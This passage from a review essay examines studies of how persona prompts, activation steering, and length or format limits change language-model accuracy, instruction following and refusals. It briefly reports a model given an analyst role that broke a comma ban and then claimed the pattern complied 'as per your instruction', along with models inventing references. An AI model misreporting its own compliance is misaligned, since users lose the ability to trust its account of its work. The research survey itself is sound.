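The benchmark results are evidence that the cap does little harm, but not that staying near the default protects capability. The researchers compared capped and uncapped models on standard problems, which are bounded tasks that keep a model near its default anyway. They did not test whether a model playing a bard is less accurate on the same problems, or whether capping restores its accuracy.

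When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis after the long coding session, its activations returned towards the Assistant's, but its answers to the personal questions became, if anything, less like the default. This may be because they steered at a single middle layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

### Persona vectors and benchmark scores

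The Assistant Axis extends earlier work on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute one by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that do not. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or change the trait by adding the vector to the activations or subtracting it from them.

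A stable benchmark score under this kind of steering is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) covers two traits in three models, with steering either during fine-tuning or when the model answers. MMLU scores stayed essentially unchanged, but steering against hallucination during fine-tuning cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination.

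The strength and timing of steering also affect how well a model performs. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), MMLU scores fell as researchers steered harder towards "evil". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares methods on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Assistant Axis study. The gentlest method kept the model within about 3 MMLU points of its unsteered score. Another lowered the score by 16 points when steering for honesty, because it also altered neutral text that needed no correction. This supports Anthropic's reason for capping activations instead of pushing them all the time.

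Steering can even improve accuracy. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports the results of steering models towards different personas in different paragraphs of their reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose in three of four models, by up to 4.4 points, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

The largest losses appear in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted individual neurons to make small models score high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings improved instruction following on IFEval, by 11 to 15 points on average. All ten also lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and low extraversion reduced them by 39.5 points. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models of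 different sizes, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

Since high and low extraversion both hurt reasoning, some of the damage probably came from disturbing the neurons rather than from the personality. The other steering results may have the same problem, because adding a vector can produce activations that no prompt would. To measure how much a persona prompt lowers accuracy, researchers have to test the model with that prompt. If they also recorded the model's position on the Assistant Axis, they could see whether accuracy falls further with distance from the default.

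## Experiments that assign a persona by system prompt

The simplest way to test a persona prompt is to ask a model the same questions with and without it and compare the scores. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023; final version 2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested nine open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and combined each question with 162 roles, including lawyer, janitor, mother and chatbot. The prompts were as short as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer".

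None of the roles scored significantly higher than a prompt without a role. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered the score, such as "ecologist" with Mistral 7B. Matching the role to the subject raised the score by only 0.4 percentage points, so a model given the role of lawyer was hardly better at law questions than one given the role of doctor.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for reasons why some roles did better than others. Their results suggest that the rarity of a role's name or prompt plays a small part at most. A role's accuracy was only weakly related to how often its name appears in books, with no correlation stronger than 0.23 in either direction. Less surprising prompts went with higher accuracy in FLAN-T5 and Mistral but with lower accuracy in Llama and Qwen. A regression that combined these measures did find slightly higher accuracy for common names and unsurprising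 prompts.

Choosing the best of the 162 roles for each question after the fact would have raised the scores considerably, but with 162 tries at a multiple-choice question, some role is likely to answer correctly by luck. No method could predict the best role, and most did little better than choosing at random.

These models had to reply with only an option number. Tests that let models reason first have produced larger effects, both positive and negative. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told 20 models to think step by step as an expert in a suitable field. On OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored 79% with a plain question, 87% when told to think step by step and 94% when also given a role.

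The largest reported gain was 44 points, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 23% to 67% on five-option algebra questions, where guessing would get 20%. Without a role, the same model solved about 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it could clearly do algebra better than by guessing. The scoring program took the first thing in each reply that looked like an answer, and it may have misread many of the replies without a role. Roles also caused large drops, with Phi-4 falling from 73% to 40% on OpenBookQA. Changes this large may reflect how the models formatted their answers more than what they knew.

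### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, started from the question of what a persona ought to do to accuracy. They set three criteria, where M(p, T) is a model's score on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) is its score with no persona:

- Expertise advantage is M(p, T) − M(∅, T) for an expert in the subject. It should not be negative.
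- Robustness is the lowest value of the same difference across a group of irrelevant personas, such as twelve people's names. It should be zero.
- Fidelity is the agreement between the expected ranking of personas, for example by education, and the actual ranking of their scores. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, and should be positive.

The team tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Gemma 2 27B did worst with very narrow expertise, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization", which hurt its performance in 22% of tasks and improved it in 11%.

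Irrelevant details lowered performance more. The prompts gave models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, with lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". The worst name or colour significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points.

Some of this could be chance, because the measure uses the worst persona in each group. Suppose a colour that makes no difference has a 2.5% chance of producing a drop that looks significant. If the six colours were independent, at least one would produce such a drop in 14% of tasks (1 − 0.975⁶), which matches the result for colours in Qwen2.5-3B. The result for colours in Llama 3.1 70B was much higher, at 59%, and a separate regression also showed significant drops for both names and colours.

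Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones by default, but they responded better to attempted remedies. One was an instruction that irrelevant attributes should not affect the answer. Another had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both improved robustness in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters and made smaller models worse. Solving a problem in the default style and then restyling the answer therefore seems to need a fairly capable model.

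Irrelevant personas can also affect agents, which are models that take actions over many steps. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B identities based on gender, origin, religion or profession. DeepSeek's score in a card game fell from 71.2% to 45.0% when told it was from Africa, and Qwen's fell from 61.7% to 37.9% when told it was White. Scores for operating-system commands and database queries typically changed by only 2 to 5 points.

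Cao and colleagues attribute these shifts to social stereotypes. But in the card game, all six identities based on race or origin lowered the scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. The researchers assigned each identity in a short opening exchange that the baseline lacked, so the exchange itself may have caused part of the loss. A baseline with a neutral opening exchange would have been a better comparison.

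### Longer expert descriptions

Operators often describe the character they want in a paragraph rather than a single line. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) varied the length of the description in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Their 12 personas were eight experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing, plus a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. They wrote each persona in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician." The longest listed branches of mathematics and common mistakes, and included an instruction to double-check every arithmetic operation.

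Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, since the figure without a persona closely matches its baseline in the full results. The researchers tested six models and give full results for five. The table shows MMLU accuracy with each model's default system prompt, with an empty one, and with a persona matched to the subject.

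| Model | Default | Empty | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% |

All five models lost accuracy, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. Part of the loss came from removing the default prompt. In R1-Distill-Llama, an empty prompt alone lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and the persona lowered it by only another half point.

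Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for the social sciences or for MMLU's "other" subjects, so they used the helpful assistant persona there. In Qwen, the science and humanities experts left accuracy unchanged, at 68.3% and 63.6%, and the whole loss came from the two groups of subjects with the helpful assistant. In Llama, the helpful assistant cut accuracy in the social sciences from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Lack of knowledge alone would not normally push a score below chance, but a strong preference for one answer letter could.

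The scoring method makes this plausible. The researchers gave the model five worked examples and took as its answer to each MMLU question whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability of coming next. The model wrote no replies, so long-winded or badly formatted ones can't have caused the loss. But a prompt that shifts the probabilities of the four letters can lower the score even if the model would have answered correctly in a normal conversation.

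Results on MT-Bench, where models write replies, were mixed. The longest personas raised scores in five of eight categories, by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information, 0.60 for science, 0.40 for reasoning, and by unlisted amounts for writing and role-play. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. These figures again seem to come from Qwen. Each category has only ten questions, and the margins of error are often about half a point, so most of the differences could be noise. Mistral's scores instead fell in all eight categories with matched personas. Coding was the only category where scores fell clearly in all three ordinary chat models.

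Personas also changed how often a model refused harmful requests. The long safety monitor persona raised Qwen's refusals on 79 JailbreakBench prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%, an increase of 14 refusals. The five-token version raised them by about half as much. The tests contained only harmful requests, so they did not measure whether the monitor also refused harmless ones.

### An error with two dice

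In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Mistral-7B made an error in the mathematics itself when given a persona prompt. They asked it for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Two six-sided dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, and only a pair of 1s totals less than 3, so the correct probability is 35/36, or about 97%.

Without a persona, Mistral reasoned this way and got 9 out of 10 from the judge model. With the mathematician persona, it wrote that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" give a total below 3, which would leave 27 of the 36 outcomes, or 75%. The judge gave this answer 1.5. The mistake is in the counting, so the answer would still be wrong under a stricter or looser reading of the format.

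The researchers chose this one example, but Mistral's average for mathematics also fell, from 9.05 to 6.10, even though the persona prompt listed accuracy as its highest value. When Mistral scored its own answers one at a time, the mathematician's answer scored higher than the ordinary one in 68 of 100 comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for long answers with visible steps. A developer relying on such a judge could conclude that the persona had improved the model's mathematics.

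### Reasoning-distilled models and the training-stage account

Two of the six models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on the output of that larger reasoning model. On average across these two, every persona raised the MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science, even when the persona was unrelated to the question. A matched expert persona did little better than a random one.

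Hu and colleagues attribute both sets of results to what a model learned at each stage of training. They argue that models acquire facts in pretraining, and that a persona switches on an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling them. Post-training teaches tone, format and refusal, and also teaches the model to respond to personas, so a persona strengthens those behaviours. The distilled models had trained mainly on reasoning, code and science, and any long prompt triggered the habits they had learned from that data. Distillation had also removed their safety training, which would explain why they refused almost nothing with any persona.

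The account would explain why longer personas lowered Qwen's accuracy more but produced more refusals. It also fits the order of the three chat models, since Llama is the most heavily trained to follow system prompts and lost the most on MMLU, while Mistral has no default system prompt and lost the least. But the three models differ in many other ways. Hu and colleagues also seem to have sorted the tasks after seeing the results. They list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining, but attribute the higher reasoning scores on MT-Bench to better formatting.

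The reversal in the distilled models is narrow. Their MMLU scores still fell, and R1-Distill-Qwen's average on MT-Bench fell from 6.78 to 6.73. The MMLU test also made these models choose a letter immediately, without the long reasoning they were trained to write, so it didn't test them as they would normally be used.

To avoid this, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that applies a persona only where it seems to help. The model writes practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and compares the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Training then teaches a small add-on to the model to reproduce the persona answers that won, and a gate switches the add-on on or off for each question. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, and its average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5. This is good evidence that a system can avoid the loss in accuracy, though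 mostly by not using the persona, since the gate left the add-on off for about 94% of MMLU questions.

### The same request with and without a role

Most of what people ask for when they assign a role is unlike a benchmark question. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had asked for something "as a data scientist" or "as a cardiologist", and made a second version of each request without the role. They added the same checkable rules to both versions, one to three per request, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. The role was a phrase in the user's message, not a system prompt. Hu and colleagues found that the persona's placement made little difference in Qwen and Mixtral, but that Llama gained more and lost less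 when the persona was in the system prompt.

In the table, "rules met" is the share of requests for which a model followed every added rule. The last two columns show changes in a judge model's scores, in percentage points of the scale. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Rules met, no role | Rules met, role | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported details |
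|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +19.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +18.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +19.6 | +0.1* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +19.3 | −0.7* |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.2* | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +10.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +1.0* | −0.8 |

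Instruction following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. A program checked whether the models followed the rules, so these scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. Expert depth, which covers details such as trade-offs and special cases, rose significantly in six models. It did not change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores for correctness and for the completeness of its procedures each fell by nearly 5 points.

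One failure shows how assigning a role can lead a model to break an instruction. A user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find German mentions of a thirteenth month's salary, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. Given the role of an analyst, it applied the ban only to the pattern. It added an introduction and notes containing four commas, and wrote that the pattern had none, "as per your instruction".

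The drop depends heavily on the rules chosen. It was largest for rules that govern the whole text, such as required or forbidden words, and smaller for rules about titles or section labels. Where commas are forbidden, a single one counts as a complete failure even if the rest of the answer is excellent. With a role, all eight models scored between 52% and 60%, although they differ enormously in size and ability. This suggests some combinations of role and rule were hard for any model. Greater length could have explained the drop, because longer replies offer more chances to break a rule, but adjusting for it barely changed the estimated effect.

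Ji and colleagues also conclude that personas increase unsupported details such as invented statistics and citations, but their table only weakly supports this. The changes range from −2.5 to +0.9 points, two are not significant, and GPT-5.4 improved. In the Qwen models, the average difference disappeared after adjusting for length. It is more likely that a role makes a model write more, and that longer text contains more unsupported details. This explanation also depends on the judge, which looked for details that the conversation did not support and did not check whether they were false.

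The main judge was Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the models tested and played the simulated user. The researchers therefore had three other models score 200 pairs of Qwen's answers. On a five-point scale, the Qwen judge put the increase in unsupported details at 0.02 points, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.05, GPT-5.4 at 0.16 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.20, so the main results may understate the increase. Qwen and Gemini scored the answers as slightly more accurate when the model had a role, while GPT and Claude scored them as less accurate.

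Judges may also reward an answer for sounding expert. In the Qwen family, the gain in depth fell by about half when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. In an extreme case, a model with no assigned role refused to write a medical case study. When assigned the role of medical researcher, it wrote one with invented references. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, while its score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5 to 2.6. The refusal had scored 5 for avoiding unsupported details because it contained nothing to check.

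Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with real system prompts. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions, and a judge scored the answers out of 5. When another model chose a suitable expert persona for each question, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed. Expert personas did better on requests for advice, and the default did better on requests to explain a concept. The average over all the scores moved by less than 0.01, so it would have hidden most of these differences.

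### Which explanations survive

These results suggest that distance from the training distribution is not the only cause of performance losses. Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians appear often in pretraining text, and "act as an expert" was popular advice soon after ChatGPT appeared. Lu and colleagues, who measured the Assistant Axis, also found that analysts and consultants were close to the default character. Yet expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU and led models to break rules. The prompt behind Llama's worst result described a helpful assistant, which is about as close to the default as a persona can be. However, the studies that found these effects did not measure KL divergence or position on the axis, so they cannot rule out a smaller effect of distance. Khan and colleagues found that unconventional roles lowered scores, which is consistent with an effect of distance, but such roles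 may also suggest a less knowledgeable author.

Another of the five explanations, that the model is imitating a less able author, cannot account for a mathematician persona that miscounts dice, but it has some support elsewhere. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points with each level of education, so an uneducated persona would score about 3.5 points below one with a graduate degree. Reasoning models may imitate such limits less readily. According to *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), assigning a role did not by itself restrain their underlying ability. More detailed prompts made Gemma and Qwen hold back, but not OLMo-3-7B-Think.

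Competition between instructions is the explanation that best fits the broken rules. Compliance fell most for rules that apply throughout the reply, and a role also affects word choice throughout the reply. Competition explains less of the drop in MMLU scores, because the five-token persona imposed almost no rules but accounted for 3.6 of the 5.3 points that Qwen lost with the longest version.

A lack of room for reasoning cannot explain that loss either, because Qwen chose its MMLU answers without writing anything in either condition. An expert's aims also do not obviously conflict with accuracy, though a prompt for warmth might.

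Names and favourite colours fit none of the five well, because they are ordinary text, set no task and imply nothing about ability. They suggest that small changes to a prompt can disturb an answer whatever the prompt means, which would also explain why Llama lost 4.4 points when Hu and colleagues emptied its system prompt. To separate this from the effect of a persona, researchers would need to compare each persona with several neutral prompts of the same length, which none of the four main studies did.

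### What the tests leave open about stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Hu and colleagues give full results only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest model that Zheng and colleagues or Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters and dated from 2024. Ji and colleagues tested much newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these are no longer among the strongest.

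Within the newer Qwen3.5 family, the loss in instruction following grew from 24.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 28.9 at 397 billion, partly because the larger model started from a higher score. This test covered only added rules, so it does not show whether a leading reasoning model would make more mistakes in mathematics or programming while playing a character, especially if it could work out the answer in its default style first. Developers may also have trained such a model on thousands of persona prompts, and a test on Llama 3.1 can't show the effect of that training.

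## Experiments that restrict length or format

Limits on length or format are simpler to study than personas because they change fewer things at once and a program can check whether the model obeyed them. Operators also often use such limits to save money, fit a small screen or pass a reply to other software.

### Why a length limit can cost accuracy

A tight length limit can leave a model too few tokens to write out its intermediate steps, as in Musawi and Lu's cipher tests. For example, a model that may write only the answer to 23 × 17 must do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. If it can write 230 and 161 first, it then only has to add two numbers already in its context.

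*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model that must choose from a finite set of outputs, without reasoning first, can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot perform some tasks with long chains of dependent steps, such as following objects through any number of swaps.

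The effect of a length limit depends on which text it applies to. A word limit on the visible answer does not restrict a reasoning model's hidden draft, whereas a cap on the draft removes working steps. A hard token limit in the software is cruder because it cuts off the reply at whatever point it has reached.

Lee and colleagues tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions, asking for answers either in free text or in a format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. Requiring a format lowered accuracy when hidden reasoning was off, but the loss nearly disappeared when it was on. Questions that led to long hidden reasoning with free-text answers usually also did with formatted ones (a correlation of 0.72), and at most 3% of the sentences in that reasoning mentioned the format.

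### Short answers to misleading questions

The best-known evidence that brevity does harm comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the AI testing company Giskard. It tested 17 models with questions based on satirical and other false stories, in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. One model answered that it was Italy and described a confidential agreement that does not exist. Models passed if they rejected the premise, said they knew of no such event, or at least did not repeat the false story as fact. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer passed.

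Each model gave about 430 answers with a neutral system prompt or none, and about 446 with a prompt that asked for a short answer. Asking for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the 11, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

In Giskard's first post on the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) argues that a short answer leaves too little room for a rebuttal, because the model has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and supply the right information. But the judges did not require all three. Their instructions give the example of a question about the first canine president of the United States, and the answer "No dog has been president" would have passed.

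The wording of the prompts may also explain the result. Three of the four concise English prompts, but only one of the four neutral ones, included a statement that the model "must answer" the question. Some models may have answered because they were ordered to, rather than because they had too little room to reject the question. Testing a prompt that asks for a few words but allows the model to reject the question would separate these explanations.

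The first edition of Phare left out reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) adds several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were better than others at refuting a false claim stated outright, but no better at noticing a false premise inside a question. The post includes no new comparison of concise and neutral prompts, but its results suggest that more room for reasoning would not be enough to solve the problem.

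### Breaking the limit or getting the content wrong

A model with a word limit can fail by writing too much or by writing something false, and a single score doesn't distinguish these failures. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) scored them separately. Nine models had to explain eight concepts, such as recursion and photosynthesis, in 35 words. Baxi shortened the prompts in steps, from about 135 words to about two, but kept the same limit on the answer. Three judge models gave each answer up to 10 points for keeping to the limit and up to 10 for accuracy.

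Compliance averaged about 8 points with the longest and shortest prompts but 6.5 with prompts of about 27 words. Accuracy rose slightly with prompt length, and its correlation with compliance was only 0.19. Baxi then removed phrases that encouraged "helpful" and "detailed" answers from the system prompts. With the 27-word prompts, removing them improved compliance in 71 of 72 cases. GPT-5's description of impressionism shrank from 149 words to 24. Baxi presents these results as evidence about reinforcement learning, although the experiment changed only the prompt.

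Using two scores is useful, but there is little reason to trust these numbers. Average compliance with the 27-word prompts is 6.5 out of 10 in one part of the paper and about 0.2 out of 1 in another, and the two parts list different models. Under the scoring rules, a 24-word answer instead of a 35-word one should earn 4 or 5 points, yet GPT-5 has a perfect average after the change. The judges also agreed poorly about accuracy (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because every answer had the same limit, the benchmark cannot show how the limit affects accuracy.

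### A 26-point gain on selected problems

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports a large benefit from brevity. Hakim tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these problems (7.7%).

Hakim then gave those 115 problems to four large and three small models with instructions to be brief. The limit was 50 words for school mathematics, 10 words for yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a letter plus one sentence for multiple choice. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and their median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much on simple problems and introduce errors in the process.

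The 26-point gain applies only to problems that Hakim selected because large models had done badly on them, and such selection inflates a gain. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and any change of prompt, even a meaningless one, makes it answer each question again with an 80% chance of success. Its score on all 100 stays at about 80. But if a researcher retests only the 20 questions it got wrong, it will get about 16 right, and the new prompt will seem to have raised accuracy from 0% to 80%. This effect, called regression to the mean, should also lower the small models' scores, since they had done well on the selected problems, and their scores did fall slightly.

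Repeating the original prompt does not guard against this. Hakim had the models always choose the most likely next token, so the same prompt would tend to reproduce the same mistakes. A neutral rewording would have been a better comparison. Hakim also picked large models that were especially prone to the problem, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound.

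Hakim did not test brevity on the other 1,370 problems. If it had no effect on them, the gain over the whole set would be about 2 points (0.077 × 26.3). A loss of 2.2 points on them would cancel that gain.

Scoring may also explain part of the gain. On the 68 multiple-choice problems, out of 115 in total, the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no clear letter, but only the brief prompt asked for a letter. On the yes-or-no questions, where even the ordinary prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim suggests that these questions need elaboration, but their "brief" prompt allowed more words than the ordinary one.

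The mathematics problems are better evidence of overthinking because they did not depend on finding a letter. The large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. But there were only 13 of these problems, and Hakim had selected them in the same way.

### The dispute over JSON

Software that reads a model's replies usually needs them in a fixed format. An operator can ask for the format in the prompt, or use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that strict formats could hurt reasoning, though JSON helped Gemini 1.5 Flash with medical diagnosis. The loss nearly disappeared when a model answered in ordinary language and a second step converted the answer to the required format. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a 10% to 30% loss in reasoning,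 and explains that JSON may force a model to fill in the answer before it finishes reasoning.

The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the free and constrained conditions did not have matching prompts. Some simple mathematics supports its defence of the method. If a model gives the next token w the probability p(w), blocking changes this to

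p′(w) = p(w) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a program needs a bare number for 7 × 8, and the model's next token is "56" with probability 0.6, "54" with 0.1 and "It's" with 0.3. Blocking "It's" leaves a total of 0.7, so the probability of "56" rises to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Z is never more than 1, so blocking can't make a correct answer in the right format less likely.

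Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for whole answers, as long as the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. The proof counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect. If "It's" would always have led to "It's 56", a human reader would have judged the unconstrained model right 90% of the time, and blocking would have lowered this to 86%.

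Nguyen and colleagues asked six Qwen models to join the last letters of several names. With the reasoning held fixed, blocking invalid answers raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. They conclude that the losses in earlier work came mostly from mismatched prompts and formats.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing the request and the blocking separately. Accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. The company was therefore right that blocking is not the main cause, but asking for a format lowers accuracy by itself, at least in these open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

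About 24% of right answers became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. This was most likely when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly a quarter of the originally wrong answers must have become right. A researcher who retested only the wrong answers, much as Hakim did, could have concluded that JSON greatly improves reasoning.

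### Long templates and unfamiliar formats

A request for JSON often comes with extra instructions about what to include. To separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 hard competition problems with three kinds of prompt. The first only told the model to think step by step. The second required JSON with labelled fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The third asked for the same content in detailed prose, without the labels.

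| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the token limit before they were finished. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no reply was cut off, so truncation can't explain that loss. Its JSON replies were also longer than its ordinary ones, so it had no less space for its reasoning. When the models reasoned freely first and wrote the JSON afterwards, Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%.

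Fan attributes the loss to formatting and reasoning competing for a model's spare capacity. This is plausible, but Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same without a format, so the only evidence that Haiku had less spare capacity is the loss Fan is trying to explain. Lee and colleagues also found that Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on mathematics with a simpler template. The template's length and the token limit probably mattered more than JSON itself.

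GPT-4o-mini's results in other settings support this. It scored 60% in free text, 51% when the only requirement was valid JSON, and 34% with Fan's long template. It scored 10% when it had to answer through a function call (a structured message to another program), because it then typically wrote no reasoning first.

One result from Lee and colleagues does suggest that the training distribution matters. GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON without loss, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when software forced it to use XML, another notation with labelled fields. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of answers. When the prompt merely asked for XML, its score fell by less than 3 points. The score of its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, fell by less than 2 points even when software enforced the format. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer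 model for constrained output mainly in JSON, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

### Controlling the reasoning itself

Nguyen and colleagues also constrained how models reasoned before answering. Accuracy would be zero under a rule that excluded every line of reasoning leading to the right answer and perfect under one that allowed only those lines, and practical rules fall in between. In their experiments, forcing a line of reasoning helped only when that line was a good one. This is almost true by definition, and they accept that nobody can generally predict which lines will be good.

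On logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano was 6 to 8 points more accurate when it answered in JSON than in free text. In free text, it began by drawing a table and filling it in before it had worked through the clues, so early mistakes spread. The JSON format had a field for reasoning, which the model used to take the clues in order. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that in a commercial product's system prompt, instructions to state the conclusion first can undo the benefit of a good step-by-step template.

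### When a limit helps, harms or does nothing

A limit usually has little effect when the problem is easy for the model. On GSM8K, JSON changed the scores of Fan's four models by at most 4 points, none significantly. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. On harder problems, a limit can lower the scores of even strong models. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

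Restricting the format is riskiest when a model without hidden reasoning has to solve a hard problem and the format leaves no room for working or puts the answer first. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the safest remedy was to reformat a finished answer. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two, while hidden reasoning improved 43 and worsened 11.

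Hidden reasoning does not prevent all the harm that format and length restrictions can do. Asking for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, lowered the judged quality of writing by 5 to 16 points out of 100, even after the researchers removed the markup. A hidden draft did not close the gap. A cap on the final reply, such as the 100-word limit in Claude Code, may also remove content the user needed, even if the model has already solved the problem.

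Restrictions on length or format help when they prevent a worse behaviour, such as guessing without reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B did this on 16% of the logic puzzles when it answered in free text, and it stopped when the format required a reasoning field. Restrictions also help when a program needs an answer from a short list, as in medical diagnosis, although part of that gain may come from the answers being easier to score.

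## Experiments that train a new style into the model

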